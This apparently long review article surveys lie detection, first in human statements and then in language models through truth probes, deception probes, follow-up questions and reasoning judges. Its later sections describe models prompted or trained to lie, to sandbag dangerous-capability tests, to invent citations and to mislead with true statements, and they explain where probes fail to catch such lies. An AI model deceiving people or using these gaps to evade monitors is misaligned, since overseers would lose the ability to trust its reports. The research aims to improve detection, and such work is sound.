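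Another popular collection contains 121 video clips from public court trials. Its creators labelled a statement as deceptive if the defendant was found guilty, and as truthful if the defendant was acquitted or later exonerated. A truthful defendant who was wrongly convicted and never exonerated would therefore count as a liar. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict verdicts, which may depend partly on how a defendant speaks. Because the trials were public, a chatbot's training data may also include reports of them.

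The Miami University Deception Detection Database avoids some of these problems. It contains 320 videos of people describing someone they like or dislike, half of them honestly and half dishonestly, as instructed by the researchers. (The activation experiment by philosophybear used transcripts from this database.)

In 2025, Miah, Anika and colleagues, in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compared language models on all three collections. They tested two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, in two ways. They either prompted each model with a few labelled examples or fine-tuned it on three-quarters of the collection and tested it on the rest. They also prompted a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are the accuracies on text alone, with the best set-up for each prompted model:

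| Model | Hotel reviews | Miami database | Court trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 62.9% | 57.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 92.3% | 57.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 2, prompted | 64.8% | 55.1% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 90.3% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 74.5% | 55.7% | 79.6% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the hotel reviews by more than 25 points for both Llama and Gemma. That would be expected if the two sets of reviews differ in ways unrelated to honesty, but it doesn't prove that they do. On the Miami database, Llama gained almost nothing and Gemma gained about 11 points. GPT-4o was the most accurate on the trials, but there were so few clips that its lead over the fine-tuned Gemma was only about five correct answers.

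### Does the skill transfer to other lies?

A classifier that had learned general signs of lying should also work on new topics. The average loss on a different dataset was up to 4.7 points, but Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance. In one example, a model that could detect false opinions failed on false statements about people's plans.

Velutharambath and colleagues argue that many earlier successes depended on quirks of the datasets. To test this, they separated lying from factual error. In the improved version of their experiment, participants picked a claim they strongly believed from a list, such as "camels store fat in their humps". They wrote one persuasive argument for it and one for the opposite claim. The second argument counted as deceptive even if it was factually correct.

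The researchers collected 804 such texts in English and 968 in German. None of the verbal cues they measured was significantly related to lying in either language, and their classifiers performed close to chance. The same kinds of classifier did much better on an older set of essays about issues such as abortion and euthanasia. Cues also changed direction between datasets. Among essays about opinions, the truthful ones had higher LIWC "authenticity" scores, but among texts about people's plans, the lies scored higher.

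This is good evidence against a universal verbal sign of disbelief, but weaker evidence against the theories based on memory, because someone arguing about camels isn't recalling an event and so has no sights, sounds or times to report. The participants also had little to lose, although the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said they would publish the texts in a public forum.

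Lies about real events are hard to detect for a different reason. Suppose the applicant did meet Priya in her office at 9:30 on Monday, but Priya fired her. The person, day and time are real, and only the resignation and the letter are invented. Researchers call false details in a mostly true account embedded lies. Software that counts checkable details would find as many in the applicant's statement as in an honest one.

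Loconte and Kleinberg asked 1,042 people to write a true account of a recent event and another version containing lies that served a purpose, such as inflating their experience in a job interview or increasing an insurance claim. Participants then marked the false parts, which made up about a third of the words on average. Almost half of the lies drew on the participants' own past experiences.

The best classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, was right 64% of the time, while classifiers based on word counts and similar features were right 55% to 58% of the time. The value of a cue depended on the situation. People who embellished a job interview used fewer words about time, place and movement than in their honest accounts, while people who lied about a speeding fine used more.

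Loconte and Kleinberg also tested a model that had been 79% accurate in earlier research on other kinds of lies. Its accuracy dropped to 56%. It still recognised 76% of the true accounts, but only 35% of the deceptive ones. They argue that embedded lies must have caused the drop, because unfamiliar data alone would also have made the model worse at recognising truths. But a model that labels most unfamiliar statements as honest would produce the same pattern, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the type of lie and how much to the new dataset.

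### Asking a chatbot

The easiest method is to paste a statement into a chatbot and ask whether the author is lying. In 2024, the communication researchers David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock tried this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The chatbots were about as accurate as people and labelled almost everything as honest, even when the prompt encouraged suspicion. Their answers still heavily favoured "honest" when the researchers told them the true proportion of lies.

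Markowitz and Timothy Levine followed this with twelve studies in 2025, and the best accuracy was 57.7%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash usually labelled people's descriptions of their friends as honest, but usually labelled interviewed students' denials of cheating as lies. Telling it to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

All of these models are now old. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reports a larger test that included two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, alongside GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models judged 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and descriptions from the Miami database. Their instructions summarised one of seven theories of deception. In half of the runs, a search program also supplied six relevant passages from that theory's main publications.

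Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6% of the time, and the extra passages made no difference. The models labelled 58.3% of the statements as true. If half of the statements were lies, these figures imply that they recognised about 63% of the truths and 46% of the lies. People in Bond and DePaulo's review recognised 61% and 47%.

The choice of theory barely affected accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but it greatly changed how often the models labelled statements as true. They did so for 32% of statements when the instructions were based on the verifiability approach, and for 88% when they were based on Levine's truth-default theory. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave the models a rule for guessing, not more information about the statements. Rewording the instructions could therefore change how many people a chatbot labels as liars without making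 it more accurate.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most inclined to believe people. None of the four was among the most capable models available in 2026, so these results don't show how well the strongest ones would do. In earlier tests by Velutharambath and colleagues, larger models were not noticeably better than smaller ones. When the models explained their wrong answers, they often treated factual correctness or the expression of a personal opinion as a sign of honesty, though neither shows that the writer believes the statement. Instructing the smaller models to reason step by step made them accuse more people of lying but did not consistently improve their accuracy.

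### Is there a ceiling at 75%?

Loconte and colleagues propose that verbal lie detection has reached a ceiling of 70–75% accuracy. Their main argument is that very different methods are about equally accurate. People trained in Reality Monitoring or Criteria-Based Content Analysis are right about 70% of the time. Interviewers who use techniques that make lying more mentally demanding are right 71% of the time, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

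Single cues do much worse. Loconte and colleagues convert the average difference between lies and truths into an accuracy with the formula

accuracy = Φ(g/2)

where g is an effect size almost identical to d, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the verifiability approach, g is 0.49, which gives 59.7%. For the word categories that LIWC counts, g is 0.26, which gives 55.2%. An accuracy of 74.4% would require a g of about 1.3, so classifiers need to combine many cues, find stronger ones or exploit some quirk of the data.

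The agreement between methods suggests that words carry limited information about lying. If a strong and general signal existed, trained assessors or 25 years of better software would probably have found it. But the agreement could be partly a coincidence. Many studies of manual methods were small and tested a scoring rule on the same statements used to develop it, which inflates accuracy. The software's average has different flaws, such as the hotel reviews.

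The 70–75% figure is also an average, and many classifiers score well above 75%. Calling it a ceiling therefore requires showing that those higher scores are exaggerated, which is plausible for the hotel reviews. But exaggerated scores also raise the average, so the accuracy software could achieve on more realistic lies may be lower than 70–75%.

It could also be higher, because the meta-analysis doesn't compare old and new models fairly. Researchers mostly fine-tuned the older transformers and mostly prompted the large language models. Miah and colleagues found that this choice alone could change one model's accuracy on the hotel reviews by 29 points. The pooled figures therefore can't show how well a recent large model would do after fine-tuning on a large, varied collection of verified lies. Loconte and colleagues want researchers to build such a collection and train a general model on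 it. They say current research practices are unlikely to lift the ceiling, but they don't rule out that better ones could.

Despite these problems, Loconte and colleagues call software the best available alternative. Unaided people do little better than chance, and manual scoring takes trained assessors a long time. Software can combine many cues and process thousands of statements, and developers can retrain it as new data arrive. For courts and other high-stakes settings, the researchers prefer simple models whose workings people can follow. They also suggest that software could count the cues and a person could make the judgement.

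This argument for using software compares it with other ways of judging credibility from a statement. It doesn't consider that people may paraphrase their statements to fool a classifier, or that the facts can be checked. In the applicant's case, the employer could check them by asking Priya.

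## How are a language model's own lies read from its activations?

Researchers can record the activations that produce a language model's statements, whereas software that judges people has only their words. They have trained two kinds of probe on these activations. A truth probe learns to separate true statements from false ones. A deception probe learns to separate the replies a model gives when behaving honestly from those it gives when behaving deceptively. Truth probes came first, and deception probes were developed partly to address their limits.

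### Training on true and false sentences

A model learns by predicting the next word, and what follows a statement depends partly on whether the statement is true. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" may be followed by a discussion of other planets. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, therefore expected a model's activations to reflect whether a sentence is true.

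A model may write a sentence that its own activations mark as false, because it writes one word at a time and can't change earlier words. Few correct endings are possible after "Pluto is the smallest", for example. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest dwarf planet.

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 short sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed the sentences to two models with about seven billion parameters each and trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using the activations from a single layer. They always tested the network on a topic missing from its training data. At the best of the five layers they tried,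 its accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT and 83% for the newer Llama 2. Prompting OPT with a few solved examples and asking whether each sentence was true gave an accuracy of only about 54%.

The classifier measured more than how likely a sentence was. OPT rated "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times as probable as "The world is round and rotates", probably because the first sentence is shorter and more common. But the classifier gave the first sentence a 0.03 probability of being true and the second 0.62.

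The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. Its accuracy was 64% with the best layer, and it tended to label too many sentences as true. Raising the threshold to a value chosen using some of the sentences brought accuracy to 71%. Despite the paper's title, the false sentences were apparently errors, not lies. Nobody had given the model a reason to deceive, and the researchers didn't check whether it would have given the right answer in another setting.

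### Finding truth without labels

Training on labelled sentences requires someone to know which are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried to replace labels with logic, using a method called contrast-consistent search. The answer to "Are cats mammals?" can't be both yes and no, so the probabilities a probe gives the two answers should add up to 1.

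The researchers run each question through the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. They then train the probe to minimise

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

where p(yes) is the probability that "Yes" is the true answer, according to the probe, and p(no) is the same for "No". The term with the difference penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The term with the minimum penalises indecision, because a probe that always gave 0.5 would otherwise get a perfect score. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

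Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, after correcting for their preference for one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. The method sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment was more accurate, which meant the score could not fall below 50%.

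In "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", the experiment most relevant to lie detection began each prompt with several questions and wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of a probe on UnifiedQA's activations did not fall, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. At least in this model, the activations still contained the right answers when the output had become less reliable.

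### What else might a truth probe detect?

Both methods failed on negated sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, with 33 billion parameters. It judged scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy. When they negated the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%.

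Contrast-consistent search scored 50–57% on pairs of plain sentences and their negations. At one layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. It had learned to detect negation rather than truth, which was enough to satisfy the loss function almost perfectly. Subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent this but did not.

More varied training data might solve the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise an objection that is harder to meet. Researchers can only train on sentences that they can label with confidence, and these are mostly textbook facts. Such facts are also commonly believed and easy to verify, so a probe that detects common belief would pass the same tests. Checking for logical consistency doesn't help, because the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the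 probability that it isn't also add up to 1. Such a probe would fail as a lie detector whenever a model's belief differed from common opinion.

Even a probe that accurately detects truth might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't treat that information as true. The model must use a pattern in its activations for that pattern to count as a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether models have beliefs. They think that keeping track of the truth could help a model predict text, and that experiments will have to settle whether models do so.

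### Directions for truth and negation

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed experiments that address several of these objections. Instead of logistic regression, they mainly relied on a simpler probe, with weights

w = average activations of true statements − average activations of false statements

The probe's weights describe a direction in activation space that points from false statements to true ones. Training the probe on statements together with their opposites prevented it from relying on features that go with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. In Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts were more than 95% accurate at telling true translations of Spanish words from false ones.

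Marks and Tegmark then checked whether the probes were detecting how probable a text was instead of whether it was true. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements like this one, so the truth probes had learned something other than probability.

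The researchers tested whether the model uses the direction by changing its activations while it labelled statements about Spanish words as "TRUE" or "FALSE". If it does, adding the direction to the activations for false statements should make the model treat them as true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations moved the labels 85% of the way from their usual values for false statements to those for true ones. Subtracting it from the activations for true statements moved the labels 97% of the way in the other direction. The direction from logistic regression, which classified the statements about equally well, moved them only 33% and 52% of the way, respectively. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore find directions that differ greatly in their effect on the model's answers.

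One control experiment weakens this evidence. A direction learned from probable and improbable text that contained no facts still moved the labels 70% and 54% of the way. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be probable. They also acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief.

The trouble with negation has a clearer explanation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that activations separate true from false statements along two directions, and approximated the activations of a statement as

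activations ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The other direction, t_P, also points towards the true statements if they are affirmative, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

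| Statement | τ | p | Shift from the topic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Tokyo is in Poland | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Tokyo is not in Poland | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Tokyo is not in Japan | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the combination t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the two parts have opposite effects on the probe's score. If t_P has the larger effect, the probe will give false negated statements higher truth scores than true ones, which would explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's results were worse than chance.

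Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that separates out t_G and adjusts for whether a statement is negated. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, it was 94% accurate on new topics, about the same as logistic regression trained on both affirmative and negated statements. Its accuracy fell to 75% on statements joined with "and" or "or", compared with 70% for logistic regression.

They also tested the classifier on statements closer to real lies. In one of 26 role-play scenarios, the model is an estate agent who urgently needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about pests. The model replied that it knew of no problem, although the prompt didn't tell it to lie. In a second version, the house has no termites, so the same reply is honest. The classifier was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search.

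This is the strongest result for truth probes, but the test was small. One of the researchers sorted 208 replies by hand, and the 95% applies only to the 104 that were clearly lies or clearly truthful. Each reply was only one sentence long. Bürger and colleagues say longer texts will probably need a better method, because the signal along t_G weakens as statements get longer.

Later designs drop other simplifying assumptions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, sort statements into more than two classes rather than only true or false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains a separate linear probe at each of six layers, between about a third and nine-tenths of the way through the model, so that it doesn't have to rely on a single layer.

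### Training on honest and deceptive instructions

Berger showed that models can deceive with statements that aren't false, so a truth probe can miss deception however well it is trained on facts. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues published *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which trains a probe to detect whether the model is being deceptive, whether or not its statements are true.

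Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe placing a simple factual statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", as if it were the model's reply. The researchers then place the same words after an instruction that replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The two replies are identical, so any difference in their activations must come from the instruction.

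The researchers record the activations for each token of the reply except the last five, and train a probe, a logistic regression, to predict from them which instruction came before the reply. Leaving out the last five tokens keeps the probe from just learning to detect false facts, because a fragment such as "The blue whale is the" doesn't yet show whether the sentence will be true. To judge a new reply, they average the probe's scores over its tokens.

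Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, using one pair of instructions and a list of simple facts. They then tested it in very different situations. In one, the model acts as a stock trader, makes a profitable trade using an illegal tip, then has to explain the trade to its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Other tests used role-play. The AUROC was above 0.96 in settings such as the first two.

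Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at that threshold. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

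The 1% false positive rate applies to ordinary chat, not to honest replies in situations that might lead a model to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that the probe may respond to talk about deception as well as to deception itself, so an honest reply that discusses fraud or explains why lying is wrong could set it off.

An earlier forum post, *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* (2024), found a similar problem with probes trained on related pairs of instructions. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it found that those probes caught most lies but also flagged much else, and were better at distinguishing the recall of facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe also often flags fiction and harmless role-play.

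### One deception probe or many?

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether better instructions would produce a better probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and none of the other factors accounted for more than 3%. The instructions mattered just as much in Llama 3.3.

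They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and others that expressed honesty and dishonesty in different ways. They tested the resulting probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies:

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten collections |
|---|---|
| Original pair of instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen in advance | 0.721 |
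| Best targeted probe for each collection, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

A single better probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032. Matching the probe to the type of deception improved it by 0.108, but this figure overstates the gain in real use because the best of 16 probes scores higher partly by luck. To measure the role of luck, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each collection and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so part of the advantage is real.

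The largest gain was on replies from a model under pressure to contradict facts that it knew. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The probe for lying under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697. In one example, the model is instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two fatal crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the original probe flags the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on outright lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe reacts when a model departs from its assigned role, even if it does so by telling the truth.

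To use a targeted probe, a company has to know in advance what kind of deception it is looking for. Natarajan and colleagues tested targeted probes on artificial examples of each of the 16 types. The probe targeted at a type beat the original probe on 12 of the types, but it was among the best three probes on only eight. Many of the probes easily detected several types, such as evasion and forgery. This suggests that the probes partly detect something that different kinds of deception have in common.

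Natarajan and colleagues believe that this common element is the intent to deceive, because changing the instructions affected the probes much more than changing the facts. But the probes are trained to distinguish between two instructions to pretend, so a probe could also do well by recognising that the model is playing a dishonest character. That would explain why the original probe flags fiction.

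*Rift* (2026) presents more evidence for a general signal. To compare models of different sizes, whose activation vectors differ in length, the study describes each vector by its similarity to the activations for 48 reference texts. A probe trained on one family of models could then detect deception in another. A probe trained only on English lies reached an average AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

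These findings are compatible with those of Natarajan and colleagues. A lie about a fact may produce similar activations in a model in English and Russian, while concealing a dangerous ability may produce quite different ones. Some kinds of deception are also easy to detect. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of a collection and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten collections. Probes can therefore almost always separate honest from deceptive replies of a kind they were trained on, though perhaps partly by shortcuts, but they have difficulty recognising new kinds.

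Cooney and colleagues try to make different lies look more alike. After the model replies, they ask it a follow-up question about whether it lied and train a probe on the activations for the whole exchange. The probe can use the same question however the original lie came about.

### Why models are easier to study than people

Researchers can record a model's activations exactly, at every layer and for every token, whereas a brain scanner measures brain activity only indirectly and with a delay. Researchers can also alter a model's activations and see how its answers change, as Marks and Tegmark did.

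Researchers can also repeat a situation with one thing changed. Bürger and colleagues could put the model in the estate agent's position with termites and then without them, and the model did not remember the earlier conversation, whereas a person interviewed twice would remember the first interview.

This also makes it possible to check whether the model can answer a question correctly before giving it a reason to lie. Cooney and colleagues began with trivia questions and kept only those that the model answered correctly after a neutral prompt. They then asked the same questions after 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, which gave about 5,000 examples. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* similarly counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the instructions told the model to deceive and it otherwise answers correctly. An employer can't check a job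 applicant's answers this way, because she would remember the neutral question when asked again in the interview.

In other ways, a model's beliefs are harder to establish than a person's. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that people reveal their beliefs through actions as well as words. Someone who keeps buying shares, for example, presumably expects them to rise. The models they studied only produced text, and anything in a prompt could influence the answer, so even the answer to a neutral question doesn't directly show what a model believes.

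The forum post on lie detectors argues that precisely controlling its activations would be much harder for a deceptive model than controlling what it writes, and compares this to the reasoning behind the polygraph. But people can learn to alter their physiological responses, and further training can change a model's activations. The tests described above mostly used lies that a prompt had encouraged. Probes do much worse on lies trained into a model. Cooney and colleagues say an important next step is to train models directly against the detectors.

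## Which gives a model's lies away better, its activations or what it writes?

The answer depends mainly on whether the model writes out its reasoning and whether that reasoning mentions the lie. In the broadest direct comparison, by Cooney and colleagues, a second language model that read the reasoning detected lies that models had been trained to tell much more reliably than any probe of the model's activations. Probes did better on models that write no reasoning. Other researchers have since built much stronger probes, but tested them under different conditions.

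### Detecting lies without activations

The simplest alternative to a probe is to show the conversation to another language model and ask whether the first one lied. Cooney and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge. They gave it the reasoning trace and the answer, but not the instructions that had told the first model to lie. It rated its confidence that the first model had lied from 0 to 10, and they counted 8 or more as a lie.

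In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed following a suspicious answer with a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions. A model that has just lied may answer these a little differently. For each question, the detector subtracts the log probability of "no" from that of "yes", so probabilities of 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give ln(0.8) − ln(0.2) = 1.39. A logistic regression learns which patterns in the numbers from 50 questions go with lying. The method needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal, though Pacchiardi's team found no good way to set a threshold.

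### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared both methods with two probes. One was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe, which they call the Apollo probe. The other was their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it just lied. They trained it on conversations in which the model was honest, lied and then confessed, or lied and then denied it. Honest models and models that deny lying both answer "no", so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which word the model was about to write.

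The researchers first prompted 31 open-weight models, with between two billion and a trillion parameters, to lie in response to trivia questions they could answer correctly. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

They then trained 13 models to lie, starting from two closely related Qwen models with 27 billion parameters and giving each trained model one of seven hidden behaviours. One type made deliberate mistakes in maths, but only when the question was in English. Another invented academic citations about AI safety. All 13 denied the behaviour when asked. To build each one, they gave a model instructions describing the behaviour, collected its responses to about 2,000 questions, and trained it to respond the same way without the instructions.

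These are the median balanced accuracies:

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lying | Trained lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations after a follow-up question | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 85% | 50% |
| Reasoning judge | Reasoning trace and answer | 95% | 82% |

Badly placed thresholds explain part of the fall. The researchers had set every threshold except the judge's so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. On trained lies, both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, even though the Apollo probe's verdicts at its threshold were close to chance. The unrelated-questions detector had an AUROC of 0.62.

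To test whether training had caused the rest of the fall, the researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, as some of the trained models did. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance, so they apparently can't detect this kind of lie, whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 85%, so its weaker performance on the trained versions seems to come from the training.

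The judge did poorly on prompted lies by four models that don't write a reasoning trace. It scored only 52% to 60% on Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and two versions of Gemma 3, while the Apollo probe scored 74% to 84% on them. A wrong answer to a trivia question could be a lie or a mistake, and without reasoning to read, the judge has little evidence of which it is.

### Why the test favours the judge

The judge's 82% on trained lies is hard to compare with the probes' scores because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the model's reasoning clearly showed its hidden belief. The judge could read the same evidence the researchers had used to label the statements as lies, and they acknowledge that this design favours the judge.

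The models might also have merely learned to recite the belief in their reasoning, so the researchers gave some of them new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. In one, the user wants a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, and the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Among the models trained to hide the user's gender, the older Qwen applied its belief in 60% of such tasks and the newer one in 78%. The models that underperformed at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. This is fairly good evidence that the beliefs weren't just recited, but it doesn't prove that a model held the belief at the moment it lied.

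The deeper difficulty is that confirming a hidden belief already amounts to detecting the lie, so every test leaves out the lies that no existing method can confirm. Smith and colleagues explain that when reasoning traces supply the labels, any deception that the model leaves out of its trace is labelled honest. A detector that merely responds to talk of deception could then get a perfect score even though it misses lies the model doesn't write about.

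Training a belief into a model doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers must still check that the model adopted it. Smith and colleagues compare this with interpreting a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by seeing whether it keeps whining when he is plainly sceptical. Observers know roughly what animals want, which helps them work out what animals believe, but nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything. Smith and colleagues think that AI agents, which can run programs and change files, may be better subjects than models that only produce text, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements.

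Some test models may also be too weak to report accurately on themselves. Llama 3.3 is the usual basis for models trained to deceive. When Cooney and colleagues asked a version without this training about four hidden behaviours, it falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for the two newer Qwen models. A detector that relies on follow-up questions could therefore fail on Llama 3.3 because the model answers them badly, even if the method is sound.

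Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detection. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector could be one of several tools for auditing a model. It could be useful even if it only responded to something that often accompanies lying, such as misbehaviour in general, because investigators would look for other evidence. The strong hope, which they consider far from achievable, is that a detector could justify confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is less than a 5% chance the model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. Even on prompted lies, the best detector that didn't read the model's reasoning reached only 91% on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested.

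### Misleading truths

All of these tests concern false statements. Berger tested whether truth probes also catch a model that misleads by saying something true. He gave three small models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth to choose from. A model could mislead someone who asked what a hippopotamus eats, for example, by replying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. After being shown two examples, Gemma 2 chose the misleading truth for 74 questions and Llama 3.1 for 67. The third model, Mistral, couldn't do this reliably.

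Berger then fed all the possible answers into the models and applied truth probes. The results varied between the three models:

| Share flagged as deceptive | Probe trained on single sentences | Probe trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 79–84% | 65–84% |
| Misleading truths | 47–57% | 64–83% |
| Honest answers | 18–28% | 5–19% |

Training probes on short dialogues helped them detect misleading truths and reduced false alarms. But the reply about African predators doesn't answer the question, and the probes might be detecting that instead of deception. A misleading truth that sounds more like an answer, such as Mr Bronston's reply about his company's Swiss account, could be harder to detect.

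Berger didn't test a reasoning judge, which might catch a true but misleading statement if the model wrote down its plan to mislead. He also argues for looking inside models on the grounds that deception succeeds only when the observer doesn't notice it, so developers who reward a model for appearing honest may be rewarding it for deceiving them well.

### Why probes fail in new settings

Moustafa and colleagues tested six probes on four kinds of lie that were absent from the training data, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The lies concerned whether the model was human, whether it knew the user's gender, whether it knew how to do something dangerous, and the answers to questions about hazardous topics. Each probe's average AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than chance. More complex probes did no better on average than logistic regression.

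When the researchers trained a new probe on half of each collection and tested it on the other half, the average AUROC was 0.93, so the activations did contain the information and the old probes were misreading it. The old probes did worst on models that denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Logistic regression had an AUROC of about 0.14 on these, which means it scored the honest answer as more deceptive in roughly 86% of pairs.

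*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a milder version of the same problem. A probe trained on deceptive role-play by a small Llama model was tested on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The probe's AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.87, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 for probes trained on those situations.

They then looked for a part of the activations that would carry over to new situations. They found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. A probe trained only on role-play, but restricted to 8 to 15 of those directions, came close to the specially trained probes in the two harder settings. However, choosing the directions required labelled lies from the new situation, which someone monitoring for an unknown kind of lie wouldn't have. When a language model instead chose them from descriptions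 of what each direction seemed to represent, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 for deliberate underperformance.

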